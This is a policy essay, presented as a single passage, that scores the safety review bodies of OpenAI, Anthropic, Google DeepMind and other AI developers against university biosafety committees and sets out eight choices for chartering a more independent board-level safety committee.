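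In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since helping engineers debug a model is useful but isn't much of an outside check.

The pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, with a more complete assessment planned for 2027. It isn't accepting payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

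*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because early publication could help an attacker. A long delay would be harder to justify if customers were already using the model.

The rules on talking to staff may be a bigger obstacle for anyone trying to learn about OpenAI's reviewers. NPR reported that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who believed that managers had misled the SSC might well keep quiet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and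 that the industry has no standards for such arrangements yet.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly how these conditions limit its work. In December, Nightingale researchers warned that the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

### Who checks the committee itself?

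If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it starts with its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If that doesn't work, it can contact the SSC directly. The SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, including anything Transluce can't publish about internal-only models.

The committee will get a technical report on OpenAI's alignment tests that managers didn't write. This could be very valuable because the committee has no known staff. The other assessors may be able to report to it too, as OpenAI's general protocols also cover oversight and dispute resolution. Anthropic doesn't seem to have described a comparable way for METR's embedded team to report to Anthropic's board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

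The arrangement helps the SSC check OpenAI, but it doesn't give anyone the job of checking the SSC. Transluce will assess OpenAI's alignment tests, which could show whether the SSC has been relying on poor evidence, but it won't assess how the SSC used that evidence. If OpenAI objected to a passage in which Transluce criticised the SSC, the SSC might have to settle the dispute.

METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report went somewhat further, because it criticised an argument that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had personally approved. Its criticisms don't show whether either of them had raised the same objections beforehand.

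Neither company appears to have promised to hold back a model if an assessor objects. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in real decisions.

The attorneys general and the AI Office are better placed to investigate a reviewing body. California's attorney general can compare the SSC's contract with what OpenAI has promised, question the company's leaders and go to court. The AI Office can ask how a company reached its decision on a particular model. The first public test may be whether either office asks what the SSC knew before the Hugging Face break-in.

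Google DeepMind's reviewers face less outside scrutiny than OpenAI's. They are subject to SB 53 and the European rules, but Google doesn't seem to have an agreement with a state about its safety council or to have announced embedded assessors. A regulator would also have to find out who approves Google's releases before it could question them.

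## Scoring the bodies against a biosafety committee

In a simple points test, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and Anthropic's full set of reviewers score fairly close to an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Google DeepMind's approving bodies and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), considered alone, probably do worse, but too little about them is published to confirm this from the totals.

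### The ten tests

Each of the five questions has a two-part test, and each part is scored 0, 1 or 2. The scale is improvised and has no standing outside this comparison, and someone else could reasonably choose different tests.

1. **Unaffiliated members:** 2 points for at least two members with no tie to the institution apart from the seat, 1 for one such member, 0 for none.
2. **Protection from removal:** 2 if leadership can't remove a member without cause, 1 if removal needs the agreement of people outside management, 0 if leadership can remove members at will.
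3. **Approval before work starts:** 2 if hazardous work can't begin without the body's approval (for AI, this means training or internal use as well as release), 1 if its approval or veto reliably covers only release, 0 if it only advises.
4. **No override:** 2 if nobody inside the institution can overrule a refusal, 1 if only the board can, 0 if managers can.
5. **Evidence:** 2 if the body gets the full file before it decides, 1 if it gets a briefing and has to ask for more, 0 if it has no right to information.
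6. **Means:** 2 if it has its own staff or can order an outside review without management's consent, 1 if it relies on the institution's experts, 0 if it has neither.
7. **Known refusals:** 2 for sworn or documentary evidence of a refusal or delay, 1 for weaker evidence, 0 if the body has never refused anything.
8. **Compliance:** 2 if leadership obeyed a refusal that was expensive, 1 if it obeyed one that cost little, 0 if it went ahead anyway.
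9. **Publication:** 2 if the members' names and the minutes are both public, 1 if only one of them is, 0 if neither is.
10. **Outside enforcement:** 2 if an outside authority can examine the body's role and penalise the institution for ignoring it, 1 if outsiders can only check the institution's wider safety promises, 0 if they can check nothing.

### The scores

If a score depends on an unpublished fact, the table gives a range. The range is 0 to 2 if nothing is known, and narrower if other facts rule out some scores. Publication always gets a single score, because an outsider can see whether something is public.

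The Google DeepMind column covers the Launch Review forum and the unnamed "governance function" in the company's safety framework, which may be the same group. For each test, the last column gives Anthropic the best score that the RSO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would earn.

| Test | IBC, legal minimum | OpenAI's SSC | Google DeepMind | RSO alone | RSO, board and LTBT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
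| 1. Unaffiliated members | 2 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Protection from removal | 0 | 1 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 1–2 |
| 3. Approval before work starts | 2 | 1–2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 4. No override | 2 | 1–2 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| 5. Evidence | 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Means | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 2 |
| 7. Known refusals | 0–2 | 2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 8. Compliance | 0–2 | 1–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 9. Publication | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
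| 10. Outside enforcement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total (out of 20)** | **13–17** | **12–17** | **4–15** | **6–15** | **11–18** |
| Power counted twice (out of 24) | 17–21 | 14–21 | 5–17 | 7–18 | 13–22 |
| Record left out (out of 16) | 13 | 9–13 | 4–11 | 6–11 | 11–14 |
| Both changes (out of 20) | 17 | 11–17 | 5–13 | 7–14 | 13–18 |

### Scores open to dispute

The combined Anthropic column is the most generous in the table because it counts both the trustees' independence and the RSO's power, though nobody has both. The RSO's own column is more realistic for ordinary Risk Reports, and the combined column is fairer for the exceptional ones that the board and the Trust must also approve.

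The trustees themselves earn a clear 2 for being unaffiliated, since Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. The newest trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The test covers only ties to the company, so it doesn't matter here whether he is an expert on AI risk.

The RSO scores 0 on the same test. That may look harsh, because a company officer can hardly be an outsider, but Anthropic sets a much stricter standard for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Those reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who is probably still the RSO, would fail the condition on financial interests.

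OpenAI's SSC gets 1 point for its chair, Zico Kolter, if his seat on the Foundation's board counts as part of his committee seat. Paul Christiano would add a second point if he has no remaining financial interest from his earlier job at OpenAI, but whether he has one isn't publicly known.

The biosafety committee, though it is the benchmark, scores 0 for protection from removal because NIH leaves the matter to each institution. At Tennessee Tech, the president appoints members for three years and decides whether to reappoint them. At UNT Health, the vice president for research appoints members, also for three years. A fixed term gives members a little security, but not much if they want to be reappointed.

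The committee's score of 2 for outside enforcement is also debatable, because NIH has rarely seemed eager to use its powers. Lowering that score to 1 would give the committee a total of 12 to 16 points, with the same minimum as the SSC.

The biosafety committee is scored as a legal minimum, which has no track record, so it gets the full range of possible scores on both tests that depend on one. The SSC's score of 2 for known refusals rests on the testimony of one witness, Kolter, who chairs the committee but was under oath.

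The European Union's AI Office may be able to see the other companies' records. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must write down their key risk decisions and the reasons for them, keep these records for at least ten years, and show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore narrow some of the ranges in the table, even if the public can't.

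Google DeepMind could reach its maximum score of 15 only if it had kept quiet about having at least two outsiders on its approving body, protection for that body's members and a history of costly refusals. If Google has no outsiders on the body and can remove members at will, which seems much more likely, the maximum falls to 11.

### Does the order change?

The five ranges for the basic total all overlap. Public evidence already supports 13 points for the biosafety committee, 12 for the SSC, 11 for Anthropic's combined bodies, 6 for the RSO and 4 for Google DeepMind.

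Doubling the weight of the two tests of power doesn't change that order, but it widens the biosafety committee's lead over the SSC from one point to three. The biosafety committee gets full marks on both tests, whereas the SSC loses points because its approval right is in a contract that OpenAI hasn't published.

Leaving out the record changes the order. Anthropic's combined bodies then score at least 11 points and the SSC at least 9, so the SSC ranks above them only because of Kolter's testimony. The biosafety committee, with exactly 13 points, is then certain to rank above Google DeepMind and the RSO, neither of which can score more than 11. The SSC could at most tie with the committee, and Anthropic's combined bodies could beat the committee by at most one point.

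A more basic flaw in adding up points is that a body can make up for having no veto by publishing a lot. An alternative is to judge each body by its lowest score on any question, out of 4 points. Without the record, the SSC gets 2 or 3 points, the biosafety committee and Anthropic's combined bodies get 2 each, the RSO gets between 0 and 2, and Google DeepMind gets 0 or 1. The SSC now matches or beats the biosafety committee, because the committee's members have so little protection.

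The order of the top three therefore depends on debatable scoring choices. Google DeepMind and the RSO alone have the lowest minimum scores in every version.

### What two votes out of five can do

Two unaffiliated members can't block a decision on a five-person biosafety committee that decides by majority if the other three support it. On a larger committee, two unaffiliated members have a smaller share of the vote.

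The outsiders' votes can still matter, because they need only one insider to join them to block a proposal. Suppose both outsiders oppose a risky proposal and each of the three insiders independently has a 20% chance of opposing it. At least one insider will then object about 49% of the time. If all five members were insiders with the same independent 20% chance, three or more would object only about 6% of the time.

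These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that members vote independently. If the insiders always vote together, perhaps because they have the same boss, the chance of blocking the proposal is 20% with or without the outsiders. Outsiders are therefore most useful on a committee where some insiders already vote independently.

Outsiders can also influence a decision without winning the vote. They can ask questions that colleagues might find awkward, and can report a breach to NIH without risking a career at the university. But they have to attend the meetings to do this. Virginia Tech requires its biological safety officer to attend when the committee reviews work at biosafety level 3, and UCLA lists the members who should be present for particular kinds of review. A university could likewise require an outsider to attend.

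Two of the SSC's five members (40%) sit only on the nonprofit's board, the same proportion as the outside members of a biosafety committee that meets the minimum requirements. Of the nonprofit board's 11 directors, two (18%) sit only on that board. Before Christiano joined the SSC, Kolter was the only one of its four members who did.

If Kolter and Christiano want to stop a model, they need the support of one of the three members who are also company directors. Those three don't work for OpenAI, so they are probably freer to disagree with management than a university's employees would be.

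If one of the company directors misses the meeting and the other two want to launch, the committee ties two against two. The model then has to wait if a launch requires a majority vote, but it can launch if a halt requires one. The public documents don't specify which rule applies.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

At Meta, management approves releases. The second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, requires the chief AI officer to approve a model before its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. A director of alignment and risk can also demand more tests or safeguards, but works under the chief AI officer. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over individual releases. Staff can report breaches anonymously, but under the procedure Meta is developing, the reports would go to an internal governance function and the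 same two executives. The framework mentions no approver outside management and no internal or external audit. Unlike Google DeepMind, Meta at least names the people responsible.

Microsoft also leaves the decision to executives. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, staff send an assessment and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. The framework doesn't appear to give anyone outside management a vote on a release, though Microsoft may have changed the process since then. It matters who can enforce such a process, in part because Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

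xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the hardest to place because its framework doesn't name anyone who approves a release. The version that the Future of Life Institute examined dates from August 2025, and it has no advisory committee, oversight body or audit. It does assign "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers. xAI links releases to benchmark results, but it also reserves the right to decide that a model's benefits outweigh the risks a benchmark has found. Somebody has to make that judgment, and outsiders can't tell who. SpaceX's directors may have some role now, but a framework written before the merger wouldn't show it.

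### How the AI Safety Index grades them

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In its July 2026 index, a panel of outside experts graded nine companies, though not Microsoft. Two sets of grades are relevant here:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
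| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D |

Anthropic ranks first in both columns of the index. In the points test, Anthropic's combined bodies outscore the SSC only when the record is left out. The index doesn't measure whether a reviewing body has ever refused a launch, so the points test without the record is probably the fairest comparison with it.

Three of the four indicators in the "governance" grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure and mission. A company could therefore get a good grade for protecting employees who complain, even if its safety committee had no power. The safety framework grades are more relevant because they cover who makes decisions and who oversees them, but they also include how well a company identifies and reduces risks.

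The Future of Life Institute's index gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 on whether it has a separate way to report senior executives, while OpenAI and Google each got 10. But the index also notes that at Anthropic, complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one board member. That route covers only one officer, so a low score is reasonable, but 0 seems too harsh.

The evidence is also somewhat old. The institute stopped collecting it on 3 June 2026, so the panel couldn't consider Christiano's appointment, the Hugging Face break-in or Anthropic's securities filing. The index is not entirely separate from other criticism of OpenAI either. Sneha Revanur, one of the seven panellists, runs Encode, and Nathan Calvin of Encode co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report. The institute says it chose panellists without conflicts of interest, and it averaged their grades, which limits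 any one person's influence.

The index and the points test mostly agree on the approval of releases. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment "independently of executive leadership".

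## Setting up a more independent body: the choices and their costs

Six AI developers may soon need a charter for a more independent safety committee. In September 2026 the chief executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX and Anthropic, and the president of OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The accord calls on each developer to form an independent board committee, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The committee would oversee the team that runs the company's safety controls, review outside auditors' reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies have since agreed to aim for a meeting of such a committee by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

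Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company could therefore meet its January target with a committee that has no staff, no veto and several members who are friends of the chief executive. The committee's value depends largely on eight choices in its charter.

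### 1. A committee, a council or an officer

A committee of directors suits decisions that could cost the company a lot, because the board can already overrule the chief executive. A council of managers is better at fixing problems early. A single officer can decide fastest and is clearly responsible for the decision. Developers can also argue, usually correctly, that insiders understand the models best.

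Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, also consider a separate legal entity that reviews the company's work under a contract. The contract could make the entity's decisions binding, and one entity could serve several developers and learn from all of them. However, the entity would need longer to find out how each company works, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to give up that much power. An internal board gets information more easily, but management can disband it.

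Meta has tried a version of the external model. Its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, can overrule the company on individual cases.

A developer can combine several forms. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the Three Lines Model, which is particularly popular in finance. The managers who provide the product are responsible for its risks, specialists help and challenge the managers, and internal auditors check the whole system for the board. At an AI developer, a council and an officer could do the daily work while a board committee made the final decisions about dangerous models.

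No legal form is enough by itself. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared Google, an ordinary for-profit company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have more unusual structures. Lévesque concluded that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest" because AI is so expensive that they keep needing to raise money. In *Coming Soon*, a summary published two weeks earlier, Lévesque argued that approaching stock market listings increase the pressure to put financial interests first.

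The phrase "any tensions" is too strong, because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed a training run, though it is not known whether either company's structure forced its decision.

A board committee's independence is at risk if it hears about models only from the chief executive. A council's is at risk if it first discusses a model after the marketing department has set a launch date, and a safety officer's is at risk if the officer approves work they helped to do.

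### 2. Appointment, term and removal

Managers can choose reviewers who understand the systems and can be trusted with secrets, but they may choose people who rarely disagree with them. Reviewers are somewhat more independent of management if directors who don't work for the company appoint them. Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if its members choose their own successors, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction through new appointments.

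When members choose new members, a badly chosen group will probably choose more people like itself, so the first appointments matter most. Google's 2019 advisory council collapsed within days over who was on it. Schuett and colleagues recommend a formation committee with enough time and expertise to choose well.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. A committee of the board's own members recommends renewals and removals, so members have less reason to please Meta's managers. If a company's managers control renewals, a single longer term, perhaps six years, protects independence better. However, short renewable terms make it easier to replace people who don't do the work.

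Removal "for cause" means removal only for reasons that the charter lists. Schuett and colleagues would require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and would rule out removing anyone over a substantive decision. A charter could put it this way:

> Only a two-thirds vote of the non-employee directors can remove a member, and only for serious misconduct, long absence or an undisclosed conflict of interest. A member's vote or opinion is never grounds for removal.

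Leaking company secrets would count as serious misconduct, which should deal with the developers' most reasonable objection to this rule.

The charter should require the same two-thirds vote to abolish the committee or narrow its job. Otherwise management could abolish the committee through a reorganisation, as Google did with DeepMind's health panel, without breaching any member's protection.

A single departure soon after a refusal may be a coincidence, but the remaining members would have good reason to ask questions if there were a second, or if a seat stayed empty for months.

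### 3. Pay and equity

Critics' most basic objection to internal review is that people who gain from a release shouldn't judge it, and reviewers who own shares in the company are the clearest case. Owning shares does give them some reason to be careful, because they lose money if a model causes a disaster. But they can lose only what their shares are worth, while the damage to everyone else could be far greater. Paying reviewers a fixed fee that doesn't depend on their decision is better.

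Unpaid members cost little and have no fee to lose, but few qualified people will do much work without pay. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, or $15,000 a year for attending both official meetings. Members of Meta's Oversight Board also work part-time but reportedly earn six-figure salaries.

Meta doesn't pay the members of its Oversight Board directly. It funds a trust several years in advance, the trust funds a separate company, and that company has contracts with the members. Because the trust already has the money, Meta can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by immediately cutting their pay. Schuett and colleagues put the board's budget at $20 million a year.

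The arrangement has two weaknesses. Meta appoints the trustees, and the trust eventually needs more money. If Meta offered less after a series of rulings it disliked, members would learn that ruling against the company can reduce their funding. The Oversight Board also mostly makes decisions that are easy for Meta to follow, such as restoring a post. A similar trust at an AI developer might come under much more pressure if its reviewers delayed an important model.

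### 4. Release only, or training and internal use too

A charter that covers only releases is the easiest to write and follow. Each release has a date, and the committee needs to know only about models the company plans to offer to others. Developers also have a good secrecy argument for this limit, because the details of a training run can be very valuable to competitors and every extra reader could leak them.

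But developers typically use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A committee that reviewed only releases might not have known during that time that the model existed.

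A charter that covers internal use has to define the term. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. This definition is sensible for a policy debate, but it would include a few engineers trying out a half-trained model for an afternoon, and no committee could review every such case. The charter could instead require approval when, for example, a model can reach the internet or more than 100 employees can use it. For training, it could require approval before any run larger than the company's biggest so far.

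A wider scope can also weaken teams' own risk assessments. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may be less thorough if they expect an ethics board to assess risks. The committee should therefore check the teams' assessments and send back weak ones, but not do the assessments itself.

If the company starts calling its launches "previews" or "experiments", it may be trying to avoid review. It's an even worse sign if committee members first learn about a model from the news. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that outside audits cover internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as its public products. An auditor could compare the committee's list of models with records of what the company's computers were running.

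### 5. Does work wait for a decision?

A charter can require the committee's approval before work proceeds, as biosafety rules do for riskier experiments. It can let work proceed unless the committee objects, as OpenAI's published framework does. Or it can set a deadline after which silence counts as approval, like the 30 days Boston's city council has to raise concerns about the riskiest research.

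Developers' main objection to waiting for a review is that it's slow and expensive. If a training run cost $5 million a day (an invented figure) and a review took ten working days, computing over that period would cost $70 million, because the computers cost money at weekends too and the review would last 14 days in all.

Suppose tests partway through the run show a worrying ability. The company can stop training while the reviewers decide, or save a copy of the model and continue. If it continues and the reviewers refuse, it has to go back to the saved copy and throw away two weeks of training.

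A review of the plans that finishes before the run starts avoids both costs.

| Arrangement | Cost if reviewers approve | Cost if they refuse | Cost of one more day of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training stops during the review | $70 million | $70 million | $5 million |
| Training continues during the review | Nothing | $70 million | $5 million, but only if they refuse |
| Review finishes before training is due to start | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, until the start date passes |

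The table leaves out the cost of redesigning a refused run, which the company would have to pay under any of these arrangements.

If reviewers refuse one time in ten, stopping costs $70 million per review and continuing costs an average of $7 million, so continuing is $63 million cheaper. But continuing also gives the model two more weeks to do whatever the reviewers are worried about. Stopping is worth the money if it prevents more than $63 million of expected harm, such as a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs more than $63 billion.

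The company pays the $63 million, but other people would suffer much of the damage from an accident. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability", along with regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Duball reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after signing the accord that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". There is a conflict in this example, though an early review removes most of it.

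The rule also changes the pressure on reviewers. If training stops, the $70 million is gone by the end of the review whatever they decide, so it gives them no reason to favor approval. But each extra day of questions costs $5 million, which gives them a reason to hurry. If training continues, they can take their time, but they are under pressure to approve because a refusal would waste $70 million of work, and the amount grows every day.

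An early review avoids both kinds of pressure if managers hand over the evidence on time. If managers are late, the reviewers may be blamed for delaying an expensive run. The charter should therefore start the ten-day period only when the file is complete, and require that date to be recorded in the minutes.

The cost could be higher or lower than $70 million. If the company could use the computers for other work that was half as valuable, stopping would cost $35 million. A delayed launch could cost much more. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $120 million a day, according to a securities filing that Lévesque cites. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, delaying it by two weeks would cost roughly $170 million in revenue.

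A reasonable compromise is to review the plans early, stop training if a test result crosses a danger threshold, and let work continue during routine reviews.

Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high quorum or a large majority can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction is cautious only if work must wait for the board's approval, since it amounts to approval when work proceeds by default.

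The committee also has to be able to meet quickly. Meta's Oversight Board normally gives at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings and two days' notice of remote ones, with an exception for emergencies. Eight weeks is too long to wait when a problem arises during training. But if managers call nearly every review an emergency, they are probably using the label to rush the committee.

### 6. Who can override a refusal?

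The simplest rule is that nobody can overrule the body's refusal to release a model. However, reviewers make mistakes, and a wrong refusal could hold back a model that would, for instance, help people fix dangerous security flaws. Developers can also argue that the directors are responsible for the company and should make its biggest decisions.

Letting the chief executive override the body is quick and makes it clear who is to blame, but the chief executive may be the person who most wants the launch. Letting the board do it is slower and probably safer.

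Schuett and colleagues suggest a contract that lets the company's directors override the reviewers' decision only by at least as large a majority. If five of seven reviewers vote to stop a model, at least eight of eleven directors would have to vote to go ahead. This makes a narrow refusal easier to overturn than a nearly unanimous one. The rule works less well if most reviewers are also company directors, as they are on OpenAI's committee, because the same people vote twice.

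Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that defies an external board's binding decision faces, at worst, liability for breaking the contract. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the cost of the delay. If it were $50 million in the training example, management might decide that paying it was cheaper than waiting two weeks.

Everyone who votes for an override should sign a written explanation of which findings they reject, why they reject them, and what evidence would change their minds. The reviewers and the outside auditor should get it the same day, and any relevant regulator should get it before the work goes ahead. The public version could come later and omit technical secrets, but it should disclose that the directors overruled the committee.

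A company can bypass a board it doesn't have to consult, as Axon did with its ethics board in 2022. Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without asking the board first, and nine of the 11 members publicly resigned. Resigning attracts attention, but each member can do it only once. Axon replaced the board with a council that comments on a limited number of products.

Frequent overrides are an obvious sign of failure. Pressure before a decision is harder to notice, such as when the chief executive phones and the committee changes a draft refusal to an approval with conditions. The committee should keep its drafts so that an auditor can check for such changes.

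### 7. Staff, lawyers and a direct line

Part-time directors can't check a long technical risk assessment by themselves. They can rely on the company's experts, who know the models but work for the managers under review. They can hire their own staff, who may take months to learn how the company works. Or they can pay outside specialists, who bring a fresh view but need access to confidential information.

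Schuett argues for an internal audit team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of senior management. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Fraud is easier to define than a dangerous model, so the benefit may not fully carry over to AI developers. Schuett also admits that internal audit slows things down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on the auditors' ability.

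*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes co-sourcing, in which the company's own auditors plan the work and track whether managers fix the problems, and outside specialists join them for difficult subjects such as model testing or cybersecurity. This seems the best choice for most developers, because few auditors can evaluate a frontier model and the company can limit what each specialist sees.

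Another model is the inspector general's office, the main internal auditor at each US federal agency. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends considering one for any government-led project to build artificial general intelligence. The separate Government Accountability Office also audits federal agencies, so a private developer that copied only the inspector general would leave out the external audit.

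The committee also needs its own lawyer. Many disputes will be about wording, such as whether a military contract counts as a safety decision, and the company's lawyers represent a client with an interest in the answer. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its nonprofit's board has separate counsel.

Employees should be able to contact the committee without going through their managers. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack and that the company ignored them. Executives had also called for faster testing. A direct line might have got those concerns to the Safety and Security Committee, if staff had trusted it enough to use it.

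A direct line to the committee also benefits the company, because an employee with a serious complaint can take it there instead of to the press, and sensitive details can stay internal. Schuett and colleagues note that managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so the committee needs to compare several sources.

All of this costs little by the standards of AI development. The Oversight Board's annual budget of $20 million would pay for four days of the imaginary training run.

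If nobody uses the direct line, the company may have no serious problems, or its staff may be afraid to use it. The committee could find out by asking departing employees whether they knew about the line and would have used it.

### 8. What to publish, and when

Developers have good reasons for some secrecy. Attackers could learn from the minutes of a safety review which safeguards are weak, and reviewers may speak more frankly in private. Meta's Oversight Board circulates its minutes to members within a week but doesn't publish them. It has sometimes let reporters into meetings. Axon's former board published two annual reports.

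The case for publishing more is that outsiders can't otherwise distinguish a careful committee from an idle one. Most of what they need to know isn't technical, so a developer could publish it on a timetable like this:

| When | What |
| --- | --- |
| Before the committee starts work | Its charter, and its members' pay and outside interests |
| On the day of a release | Whether the committee reviewed the model, when it received the complete file, and what it decided |
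| Within 90 days of an override | The directors' reasons, without technical secrets |
| Every year | The number of reviews, refusals, delays and overrides, and the committee's staff and budget |

The committee may sometimes have to keep a decision secret for longer, such as one to stop a model that nobody outside the company knew about. It could still include the decision in the annual total. An outside auditor could check that total against the full records. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance that would show readers how much confidence to place in such a check.

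Numbers are much more useful than descriptions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for specific figures on the support it gives its committee, so that outsiders can follow them from year to year. If a company publishes a staff count one year and only calls its oversight "robust" the next, it has probably cut the staff.

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A charter could set a date for the auditors' first report and require the committee to publish its response. A company that can't settle all eight choices by the end of January could at least publish a draft by then so outsiders can look for gaps.
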